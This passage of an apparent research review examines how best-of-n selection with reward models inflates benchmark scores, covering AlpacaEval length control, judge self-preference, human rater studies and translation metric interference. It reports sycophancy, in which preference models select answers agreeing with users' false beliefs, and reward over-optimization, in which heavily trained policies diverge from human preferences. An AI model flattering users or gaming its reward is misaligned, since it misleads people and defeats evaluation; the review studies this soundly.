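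Suppose θ is −0.8 and φ is 0.6, and ignore the difficulty term. On a prompt where the system's answer is one standard deviation longer, the regression predicts a 41.5% chance of winning. Removing the length term lowers that to 31.0%.

Changing the prompt affects the adjusted score much less than the unadjusted one. GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled score ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 under the same instructions. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation with people's votes in Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, found a lower correlation of 0.91 among 20 top models. None of those 20 is a best-of-n system, so the agreement doesn't show that the benchmark correctly measures the gain from selection.

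Some of the length effect remains after the adjustment. Claude 2.1's adjusted score rose from 25.3 to 30.3 when the instructions asked for more detail. Part of that rise may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful, and the regression can't separate useful detail from padding. A developer can also cheat by cutting weak answers down to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to a set of GPT-4 answers, the cut answers scored 3.7 without length control but 25.9 with it. Adding a penalty on large values of φ lowered the length-controlled score to 12.2.

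More importantly for best-of-n, the regression attributes everything except length and prompt difficulty to the system's strength. If a selector picks answers with more bullet points and the judge scores such answers higher, the length-controlled score counts the whole gain as quality. Dubois and colleagues note that a developer could add terms for other biases in the same way. LMSYS (2024) later did this for the human votes in Chatbot Arena, adding style terms to the regression that turns votes into ratings.

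### The Snorkel entry

Snorkel AI started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model that scores 14.72 on AlpacaEval 2 without length control. The company sampled five responses per prompt, ranked them with PairRM, and trained the model to favor the top response over the bottom one. After three rounds the model scored 30.22, a gain of 15.5 points, which put it third on the leaderboard in January 2024. Using PairRM to choose among 16 responses at answering time added another 4.6 points, raising the score to 34.86 and the rank to second, behind GPT-4 Turbo.

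The 4.6-point difference is probably not due to chance. Its standard error would be about 2.3 points if the judge gave only all-or-nothing verdicts and the two runs were independent. The true standard error is smaller because the judge outputs probabilities and both runs use the same prompts.

The company's model card reports the two scores separately, but Snorkel AI's April 2024 blog post, *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)*, does not. In it, the company wrote that its open-source model had placed second and that the new length adjustment had lowered "our score" from 34.9 to 30.0. Both scores are for the model combined with PairRM, and the leaderboard that Dubois and colleagues reproduce labels the entry "best-of-16". The post explains the training but never mentions the selection among 16 responses.

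*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a paper from another group, lists the score of the model alone as 26.4 after length adjustment. A reader of the blog post who downloaded the model would expect 30.0. In the paper's length-adjusted ranking, that difference moves the model from above Mistral Medium (28.6) and Claude 2 (28.2) to below both. The post also mentions a lead of more than seven points over the next competitor, which would have been 4.6 points smaller without selection.

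Nothing suggests that the company meant to mislead anyone. It had asked the leaderboard's maintainers for the length adjustment that lowered its score by five points. Dubois and colleagues remark that users usually think of a benchmark as measuring a model rather than a whole system, and the blog post shows that even a system's developer can easily do the same.

#### Did a shared taste for length produce the gain?

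In the model card, Snorkel AI warned that the judge favors longer responses and that PairRM might too, which could have made the trained model wordier. By April the company was stating PairRM's bias as fact. The answer lengths Wu and colleagues report support a bias toward longer responses in training but not in selection. Training raised the average from 1,676 to 2,736 characters, and choosing among 16 answers then lowered it to 2,616. Using PairRM to select among the original Mistral model's answers also lowered the average, from 1,676 to 1,529.

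A bias toward longer answers may therefore have raised the trained model's raw score, but it doesn't explain the further gain from selection, which was still 3.6 points after length adjustment.

It is less clear why a selector that favors long answers would pick slightly shorter ones. One possible reason is that PairRM reads at most 412 tokens of each candidate. At about four characters per token, it would miss the last 40% of a typical answer from the trained model, so extra length there could not raise the score. PairRM's bias toward long answers may also be weaker than the company thought. Wu and colleagues infer the bias from a comparison of three training methods. In the final round, PairRM ranked the method with the longest answers first, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it the lowest score. Length is a plausible reason for PairRM's preference, but the methods also differed in other ways.

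These figures also don't rule out that the reward model and the grading model may both score answers higher for something other than length, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout. Testing for that would require grades from another source for the same selected answers.

### Other best-of-n entries

The table compares systems with and without selection, with the single-sample figure first in each cell. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with the SPPO method, using PairRM's preferences, and then used PairRM to choose among 16 answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Storm-7B and selected its answers with Starling-RM-34B, the reward model that had also guided its training. The Samba-CoE figures come from Dubois and colleagues, who don't name its selector.

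| System | Selector | n | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM | 16 | 14.7 → 17.9 | 17.1 → 22.5 | 1,676 → 1,529 |
| Snorkel's model | PairRM | 16 | 30.2 → 34.9 | 26.4 → 30.0 | 2,736 → 2,616 |
| SPPO, round 1 | PairRM | 16 | 23.5 → 27.8 | 24.8 → 28.7 | 1,855 → 1,901 |
| SPPO, round 3 | PairRM | 16 | 31.0 → 34.9 | 28.5 → 32.1 | 2,163 → 2,174 |
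| Samba-CoE v0.2 | not named | 16 | 21.8 → 27.0 | 27.6 → 31.5 | 1,469 → 1,578 |
| Storm-7B | Starling-RM-34B | 8 | 50.3 → 59.6 | 50.5 → 58.7 | 2,045 → 2,259 |
| Storm-7B | Starling-RM-34B | 64 | 50.3 → 63.0 | 50.5 → 61.6 | 2,045 → 2,340 |

With 16 samples, selection adds 3.6 to 5.3 points after length adjustment. Storm-7B gains 8.2 points from eight samples and 11.1 from 64. On the same benchmark, the two reward models that Song and colleagues tested added at most two points to Llama-3-8B's raw score with 16 samples.

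Storm-7B's larger gain could come from the size of its selector, Starling-RM-34B, which has 34 billion parameters, compared with 0.4 billion for PairRM. But Starling-RM-34B was also trained on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked the responses, and AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo, a later model from the same series, as its judge. The selector may be better at recognizing good answers, or better at recognizing answers that GPT-4 ranks highly, and the scores alone are consistent with both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is their only stand-in for human judgment.

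Their results with beam search suggest that some of the gain does not require a selector. Beam search keeps several of the most likely partial answers at each step and uses no reward model. It raised Storm-7B's adjusted score from 50.5 to 55.1, more than half of the gain from best-of-8, with slightly shorter answers. Comparing best-of-8 only with ordinary sampling therefore makes the selector look more necessary than it was.

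With best-of-n selection, Storm-7B scored higher than GPT-4o, which scored 57.5. The combined system of Storm-7B and its selector has 41 billion parameters, most of them in the selector, and writes up to 64 answers to every prompt.

### How a selector can come to resemble the judge

When the selector and the evaluator make the same mistakes, a benchmark overstates the gain from selection by the ratio derived in the mathematics section. This can happen in three ways.

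In the extreme case, the same model selects the responses and grades them, which raises the score even if the model's ratings have nothing to do with quality. This doesn't apply to the selectors named in the table, because none of them is GPT-4 Turbo.

A developer can also train the selector on labels from the judge or a closely related model, as with Starling-RM-34B. The reward model then learns the judge's mistakes as well as its good judgments, because the labels don't distinguish them. PairRM's training data includes some AI feedback, since UltraFeedback is one of the six datasets listed on its LLM-Blender model card. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe the data as human preferences and stress that their method needs no supervision from GPT-4.

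Finally, two models with no direct connection can share preferences for length, format or confidence, because both learned from people with those preferences or from texts that reflect them. A notice on the first version of Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* cautioned that GPT-4 and Claude may favor longer outputs and models trained on their own outputs.

### Evidence on related models

#### Training data from the judge

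*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge favors models trained on its own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of two pretrained models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three models that had written the answers each judged the fine-tuned models in pairs on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

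The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50%. Each judge is 10 points above that average, so the leakage score is 10/50, or 20%.

| Judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
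|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large in both pairs that include Gemini and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread. But the score only compares judges with each other, so it can't show which judge is biased. It also wouldn't detect a bias that GPT-4o and Llama share, such as a preference for the same style.

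The score was higher when the judges were more closely related to the models that supplied the training data. It was 23.6% when GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash both supplied the data and judged, 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged instead, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges.

In the variation most relevant to best-of-n, the students learned only from the judges' preferences between pairs of responses, much as a reward model does, and never saw the judges' writing. The leakage score averaged 5.2%, and was 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2. This suggests that preferences pass on a judge's tastes less strongly than text does. However, the result may not carry over to best-of-64, which picks the most extreme of 64 responses, because the students learned from choices between only two.

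Li and colleagues also looked for the features responsible for the leakage. They had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the answers to remove the students' style, format or wording while keeping the content. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the format and 11.2% without the wording. This fits the idea of shared tastes in presentation. But having one model rewrite every answer also makes the answers more alike, which alone could lower the score.

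#### Answers from the judge

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models on 620 questions from practicing physicians. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, seeing them in random order and without knowing which model had written them. The main measure compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank the other seven models give that answer. Because both ranks are for the same answer, its quality cancels out.

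All eight models favored their own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the grading criteria barely changed it, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it slightly, so hiding the models' names does little to prevent this bias.

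Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which rankings are medically right. It does show that the eight judges can't all have ranked their own answers correctly. If they had, the share of rival answers that each judge placed below its own would have averaged 50% across the judges, but it averaged 65%.

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A strict judge can give every answer a low score and still rank its own first, so a developer who looked only at the scores would miss this bias.

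Longer answers ranked better here too, by 1.31 places for each doubling in length. But on these questions, models favored their own answers less when those answers were longer than usual, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the self-preference.

#### What this means for reranking

Li and colleagues studied the origin of training data, and Ansari and colleagues studied authorship, but neither study involved reranking. In best-of-n, one policy writes all the candidates. If a judge overrates that policy's answers in general, both the single-sample score and the selected score go up, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of the bias. The gain is inflated only if the selector picks the answers with features that the judge overrates.

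The two studies make this plausible, since judges evidently respond to features that have little to do with content, such as style and format, and these vary from one sample to the next. But the figures of 23.6% and 1.22 places are not estimates of how much reranking inflates a score.

### Agreement between accurate judges

A reward model and a judge model can also agree because both are right. If the reward model reliably picks the better answer and GPT-4 Turbo reliably recognizes it, the score should rise. Reward models do pick correct answers more often than chance on mathematics problems graded with an answer key instead of a judge model. So evidence that the two models are related, or often agree, doesn't prove that the gain is false.

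Two judges can agree unusually often without sharing any biases, because some pairs of answers are easier to judge than others. Suppose each judge picks the better answer 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Now suppose both judges are always right on half the pairs, and on the other half each is right 60% of the time, again with independent mistakes. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but they now agree on 76% of pairs.

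#### A judge of independent origin

A better test is to regrade the same single-sample and selected answers with a judge that had no part in the selector's training. If the gain disappears, that is strong evidence that it came from preferences shared by the selector and the original judge.

A gain that only shrinks under a different judge is harder to interpret. In the Gaussian model from the section on the mathematics, if the judge's errors are independent of the selector's, the measured gain equals the true gain multiplied by the judge's correlation with quality. A less accurate judge therefore gives a smaller gain even when nothing is wrong with the original one. Using several judges from different developers helps, but they may all favor long or confident answers.

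*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, described in the first section, partly follows this design because its two evaluators are separate from its selector. Dubois and colleagues compared judges from three developers on AlpacaEval (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large) but did not include any reranked systems. All three judges ranked five models in the same order, which is reassuring for comparisons between very different models.

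The scores varied more than the ranking. Mistral Large scored 32.7 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28.2 with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5 with itself. As a judge, Mistral Large scored the other three models ranked below GPT-4 Turbo about 7 points higher on average than GPT-4 Turbo did, and scored itself 12.8 points higher. That difference of about 6 points is larger than most of the selection gains in the table above, so a stable ranking of five models doesn't show whether a four-point gain is real.

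#### Correcting the judge with human labels

A developer can use human labels to measure how often a judge is wrong and to correct its scores. Li and colleagues tried this on human-labeled pairs of responses in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. The rate at which GPT-4 wrongly preferred that model's response was 17.8 points higher than the rate at which it wrongly rejected it. Calibrating the judge on a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points, while paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce it.

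Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a general method for right-or-wrong verdicts. It needs two numbers from a set of answers that people have also graded. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, q₀, is the share of bad answers that it rejects. If a share θ of the answers is truly good, the judge will on average accept a share

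$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that correctly labels 90% of good answers (q₁ = 0.9) and 70% of bad answers (q₀ = 0.7). Its scores are too high for any system with fewer than 75% good answers and too low for any system with more.

Suppose 40% of a policy's ordinary answers are good, and best-of-n selection raises this to 50%. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, the share of answers it accepts would rise from 54% to 60%, which understates the improvement. But if the selector tends to pick the same kinds of bad answers that the judge accepts, the judge's specificity on selected answers might fall to 0.5. It would then accept 70% of them, and the measured gain would be 16 points instead of the true 10.

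The correction works only if the human labels come from the selected answers. With error rates measured on ordinary answers, the formula turns 70% into 67%. The apparent gain is then 27 points, which is worse than with no correction. With the selected answers' specificity of 0.5, the formula gives the correct figure of 50%. The labeled answers can include a different proportion of good ones, but the judge's two error rates must be the same on the labeled and selected answers, and selection by a related model can change those rates. Comparing the error rates on ordinary and selected answers therefore directly tests for shared tastes.

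The correction also makes the estimate less precise. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, labeling 100 good and 100 bad selected answers in this example would leave a margin of error of about 14 points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. If people simply graded a random sample of 200 selected answers, the margin would be about 7 points. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected judge is more precise than human grading alone only when the judge is fairly accurate. Here the judge accepts half of the bad selected answers, so the developer would do better to report only the human grades.

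## What human raters found

Human raters can check whether a gain measured by a judge model is real, although they have their own biases. Two early OpenAI studies had people evaluate best-of-n responses. More recent human evidence comes from machine translation, where professional translators regularly rate systems that automatic metrics have also ranked.

### Summaries and web answers

Stiennon and colleagues chose among up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post using either one of three reward models or ROUGE, an older metric that counts word overlap with a human-written summary. With ROUGE, human preference for the chosen summaries peaked at a smaller n and a substantially lower rate than with any of the reward models, then declined much faster.

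The chart the study is often remembered for, in which human preference rises and then collapses, shows reinforcement learning, not best-of-n. The researchers trained several policies against an earlier reward model, allowing each to move further from the original than the one before, and had people compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light training helped, but with heavy training the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. One of the heavily trained policies had a KL divergence of 250 from the original, while best-of-2,048 reaches only 6.6. At equal average reward, people judged the summaries from the two methods to be of similar quality, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues later found in simulation.

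Human evidence is sparser at large n. The data for Stiennon and colleagues' final reward model included 602 comparisons between human-written summaries and best-of-128 picks by an earlier reward model, but only 52 for best-of-512. A preference rate based on 52 comparisons has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

Nakano and colleagues had people compare answers from their 175-billion-parameter web-browsing model with and without best-of-64. People preferred the selected answer 68% of the time, counting ties as half. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model reached 58%, and combining the two methods was little better than selection alone. The researchers suggest that selection worked well partly because each attempt could visit different websites, so the candidate answers were based on different evidence.

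At n = 64, the reward model would score its own pick higher than the alternative about 98% of the time. Inconsistency among raters explains only a small part of the gap between that figure and the human raters' 68%. Nakano and colleagues' raters agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. In the Gaussian model from the section on the mathematics, raters that inconsistent would still prefer a perfect selector's picks about 94% of the time. A rate of 68% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3 between the reward and one rater's judgment.

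Nakano and colleagues also compared the best-of-64 answers with answers written by people:

| Best-of-64 compared with | Rate at which people preferred best-of-64 |
|---|---|
| The same model's single answers | 68% |
| Answers by people using the same browser | 56% |
| The highest-voted answers on Reddit | 69% |

The last two rows measure the whole system, including the web search and the training on human demonstrations. But the model probably needed selection to beat the people using the browser. If the Bradley–Terry formula held exactly across these comparisons, the same model without selection would have beaten them only about 37% of the time.

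The researchers kept about 5,500 comparisons for evaluation across the whole project. If the 68% figure came from 300 of them, its standard error would be 2.7 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be chance. They also trained a second reward model on separate comparisons and found that it predicted human preference for best-of-n answers well. This gives some support for checking a selector with a held-out reward model, but the result covers n only up to 64, and both reward models were trained on comparisons from the same group of raters.

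For the first two comparisons in the table, raters followed the procedure that had produced the reward model's training labels. They can therefore share the reward model's mistakes, just as a judge model can when its labels trained the reward model. The Reddit comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, but it is more independent because Nakano and colleagues hired new raters, gave them minimal instructions and removed the citations from the model's answers.

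### Sycophancy

Raters and reward models can share a mistaken preference for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses. They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and fitted a regression to the human choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred, though people also tended to prefer more truthful responses.

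They then tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. This preference model had learned partly from those comparisons. An older Claude model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and the preference model picked the best from up to 32 of them. For comparison, they ran the same preference model with a short exchange added before each prompt, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees.

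The ordinary preference model consistently selected more sycophantic responses than the version instructed to prefer truth, but its selections were still less sycophantic than unselected responses on two of the three measures: changing an answer to fit the user's stated belief, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. In contrast, when Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Claude 2 against the same preference model, repeating users' mistakes became more common.

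A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The researchers instructed the older model to agree with the user's false belief, sampled 4,096 responses to each, and had Claude 2 check whether the selected response corrected the user. Selection again reduced sycophancy on average, but about 75% of the selected responses to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. An oracle that always preferred a truthful response reduced this to about 25%, so about three quarters of these misconceptions had a truthful response among the samples. The preference model selected one in only about a third of those cases.

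People did not grade any of these selected responses against unselected ones. In a separate test, crowd workers compared truthful corrections with persuasive sycophantic responses, each chosen from 4,096 by a preference model. Five workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The experiments show that a selector can pass over truthful answers in its pool, and that an overall preference rate may not reveal this, since people sometimes prefer the false answer too. They don't show that best-of-n made answers less truthful than a single sample. A developer who cares about truthfulness has to measure it separately from preference, before and after selection.

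### Reranking in machine translation

Translation systems have used two forms of selection for years. In quality-estimation (QE) reranking, a learned metric reads the source text and one candidate translation and outputs a score, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score. This is best-of-n with a reward model under another name. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric u that compares a translation with a reference. No human reference exists when the system is running, so the other candidates stand in for one:

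$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(y_i, y_j).$$

The method returns the candidate that agrees best with the whole pool according to the metric, and requires about n² comparisons. The similarity bonus of Jinnai and colleagues, described in the section on simulations, comes from the same idea.

The best-known metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. They include COMET, its relatives XCOMET and CometKiwi, and Google's MetricX. Researchers also use these metrics to rank systems, so they can easily end up grading a system with the same metric that selected its output, or with a closely related one.

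#### Automatic and human ranks at WMT

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual contest and publishes an automatic ranking, followed by a human one. In 2024, Unbabel entered Tower-v2, a 70-billion-parameter model that used COMET for MBR decoding. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) report in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* that Tower-v2 ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics but not by human evaluation. Human raters ranked GPT-4 first for English to Chinese. The researchers were affiliated with Unbabel, so they had no obvious reason to play down its result.

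The automatic ranking in 2024 used MetricX and CometKiwi, not COMET itself, so grading with different metrics didn't prevent the discrepancy. But the contest didn't measure how much reranking helped or hurt, because the organizers had no version of Tower-v2 without it. Reranking may well have improved Tower-v2 without making it the best system in every language.

The WMT organizers told readers in both 2024 and 2025 to rely on the human ranking. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, called it superior to the automatic ranking. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that the automatic ranking may favor systems that rerank. They had tried to limit this bias by combining three trained metrics with two language models as judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A,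 but some contestants had used the same judging method as a reward model.

Trained metrics and language-model judges can disagree sharply. In English-to-Czech translation, a 9-billion-parameter system called Laniqo and Anthropic's Claude 4 received almost the same combined rank, 8.6 and 8.8, where 1 is best. XCOMET, a trained metric, scored Laniqo much higher than Claude, at 0.608 against 0.522, while GPT-4.1, used as a judge, scored Claude higher, at 83.0 points against 69.9. Selecting outputs with a trained metric would produce this pattern, but so would training on data filtered by such a metric, and the ranking doesn't show which systems did either.

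Automatic scores also affect which systems people rate. The 2025 contest had 36 teams, and the budget covered about 18 systems per language pair. The organizers chose the eight best small open systems by automatic score and filled the remaining places with the best of the rest. The automatic rank became the official result for every system left out. A system that reranks with a metric related to the automatic scores may therefore displace a better one from the human evaluation.

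#### A controlled test with translators

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared one model's translations with and without selection. Gemini 1.0 Pro generated 128 candidates for each passage, and each of several metrics selected one. The baseline was greedy decoding (temperature zero). Human raters evaluated 400 passages in each of six language pairs.

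The raters marked every error they found. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), an earlier study of MBR decoding, used the same general method with nine professional translators. Each major error added 5 points to the score, each minor error 1, and each minor punctuation error 0.1, so a lower score is better.

Kovacs and colleagues tested eight single metrics with human raters, and selecting translations with any one of them did not generally improve on greedy decoding. In four cases the selected translations were significantly worse, for example when MetricX selected translations from Chinese to English. People rated the translations selected by MetricX-QE, the version of MetricX that needs no reference, below the greedy ones overall, but six other automatic metrics scored them higher than the greedy ones. These six included all five tested members of the XCOMET and CometKiwi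 families. The average XCOMET-XXL score, for example, rose from 82.3 to 84.4.

The errors that people marked suggest what went wrong. These are the average error points for Chinese user reviews translated into English.

| Selection method | Fluency | Accuracy | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 0.51 | 1.23 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| MetricX, by MBR decoding | 0.22 | 2.36 | 0.35 | 2.93 |
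| MetricX-QE, by reranking | 0.18 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 2.71 |
| Combination of metrics | 0.34 | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.06 |

Selection with MetricX more than halved the fluency errors but nearly doubled the accuracy errors, and the total rose by a statistically significant amount. In one passage, a seller says an order hasn't shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. XCOMET-XXL gave it a perfect score of 1.000, while the human rater penalized it 10 points for accuracy errors.

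Selecting with MetricX reduced accuracy errors from 2.32 to 0.89 on user reviews translated from English to German, but selecting with a single metric made accuracy worse across most language pairs.

Kovacs and colleagues point out that MBR decoding with MetricX doesn't use the source text, so it can select a fluent mistake that many candidates share. That can't be the full explanation, because selection with MetricX-QE, which does use the source, led to similar errors. They also suggest that selection used to help mainly by improving fluency, but that modern models are already fluent. This would explain why raters in earlier studies, including *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, favored MBR decoding with a single metric. In the newer test, raters scored even the greedy translations better than the professional reference translations.

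The choice of baseline may also explain part of the result. Greedy translations may be better than typical random samples, as the temperature-zero programs were in Song and colleagues' HumanEval test. If so, the selected translations could have been better than random candidates and still lost to the greedy ones.

#### When the evaluator is a relative of the selector

Pombal and colleagues call the problem metric interference. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2 to generate 20 Chinese translations of each English passage, then selected among them by MBR decoding. Each row of the table is a selection method, and each column is an evaluator. BLEURT is another neural metric, and chrF measures character overlap with a human reference.

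| Selection by | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 43.45 |

Each evaluator gives its highest score to the translations it selected. A developer who selected translations with COMET would see an improvement on XCOMET but a decline on both BLEURT and chrF. When two ordinary systems differ by more than one COMET point, people would normally prefer the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that this estimate is probably too optimistic after selection with COMET.

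The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since a good translation can use different words from the reference. The human ratings are more informative. In the 2024 contest's English-to-Chinese ratings, Pombal and colleagues found that the same difference in human scores corresponded to a larger COMET advantage for the reranked Tower-v2 than for GPT-4.

Language models used as judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2, a model built for grading, selected Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

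### Proposed corrections

Kovacs and colleagues got better results by selecting with many metrics. Each metric ranks the 128 candidates, and the system returns the one with the best average rank. The most successful combination included neural metrics and older ones based on word overlap. People rated its translations significantly better than greedy ones overall, and it was the best method in five of the six language pairs. This is stronger evidence for ensembles than the simulations provide, because people did the grading. It also suggests that an ensemble should combine different kinds of metrics, whereas the five reward models of Coste and colleagues were all of the same kind.

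Pombal and colleagues instead correct the evaluation with a method called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations from a system that did no selection, and then replaces the reranked system's COMET scores with the predicted ones. If COMET scores a translation unusually high and the other metrics do not, the predicted score will be lower than the original.

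They tested this on comparisons between Tower-v2 and its rivals in the 2024 contest. They scored metrics by how closely their results, and the confidence in those results, matched those of human raters, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Evaluation method | All rivals | Strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
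| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust scores highest, but its advantage over uncorrected COMET is negligible across all rivals and small against the strongest ones. A variant reached 0.8656 across all rivals, but it was the best of 18 versions on the same test data, so its advantage may not carry over to other data. MetricX and XCOMET did no better than COMET, even though COMET was used to select the translations, so changing to another neural metric would not have solved the problem.

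*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a reranker that compares candidate translations in a round-robin vote. Its choices correlated much better with human judgments than those of standard metric-based selection. This fits the evidence from chat responses that direct comparison can reveal differences that separate scores miss, but the higher correlation doesn't show that people preferred the final translations.

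### How far to trust the raters

Human raters also like long answers. Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarizer with reinforcement learning and found that people's preference for it over human-written summaries dropped by about five points, to roughly 65%, after they controlled for length. The reward model favored length more than the raters did. When an editor had improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher 66% of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, both figures were 89%. A human evaluation would therefore expose some of this selector's bias toward length, but not the part that people share.

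Raters find mistakes harder to catch when the writing is fluent. Nakano and colleagues found that raters struggled to spot subtle fabrications, so they asked raters to judge whether an answer's references supported its claims. They acknowledge that this encourages a model to pick references that raters find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. Training and supervising raters helps but takes effort. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their raters closely because, in an earlier project, raters had approved summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor.

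Translators who mark individual errors are better able to notice a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, because they can check it against the source. This makes the translation studies the most reliable human evidence on this question. But in Kovacs and colleagues' study, only one person rated each translation, all the translations came from one model, and the results for each type of text are based on fewer than 400 passages.

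Translation is also a narrower task than chat. The source text fixes most of what a good translation must contain, so good candidates differ less than good answers to an open question. A chat reward model has to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness, tone and much else, so selection can improve answers more but can also go wrong in more ways. The failure of single metrics to beat greedy translation is therefore a poor guide to how well a chat reward model would do, and the 68% that Nakano and colleagues measured shows that selection can produce a gain people notice.

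Smaller gains take more comparisons to measure. If people truly prefer the selected answer 53% of the time, a study needs about 1,100 comparisons to get a margin of error of three points. Nakano and colleagues' comparisons took about ten minutes each, and at that rate the study would require roughly 180 hours of rating.

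## Training the model on its selected answers

Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so the gain disappears when the policy runs without the selector. To keep the gain, a developer can train the policy on the answers the selector picked. If the training works perfectly, one response from the new policy is as good as the best of n from the old one. The developer then generates the extra samples only during training, instead of every time the model answers a prompt. Training also changes the model's single-sample score, which best-of-n alone does not.

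### Fine-tuning on the best response

The simplest version is rejection sampling. As Lambert describes it, developers choose a set of prompts, have the current model write several responses to each, rank the responses with a reward model, and fine-tune the model on the top ones. He notes that published work gives few details about which prompts and reward models developers use.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes one of the better-known examples. In each round, Meta's researchers sampled K answers per prompt from their latest chat model and fine-tuned it on the one that their best available reward model scored highest. They treated the gap between the highest and the median reward among the samples as the potential gain from fine-tuning, but this is an upper limit, and a trained model can fall well short of it. Meta kept the method for the next generation, typically with 10 to 30 samples per prompt,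 according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Training a model on its selected answers can make it lose skills it already had. One version of the Llama 2 chat model became worse at writing rhyming lines, although the models were improving overall. Meta had trained that version only on samples from the previous round. Adding the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training data largely fixed the problem.

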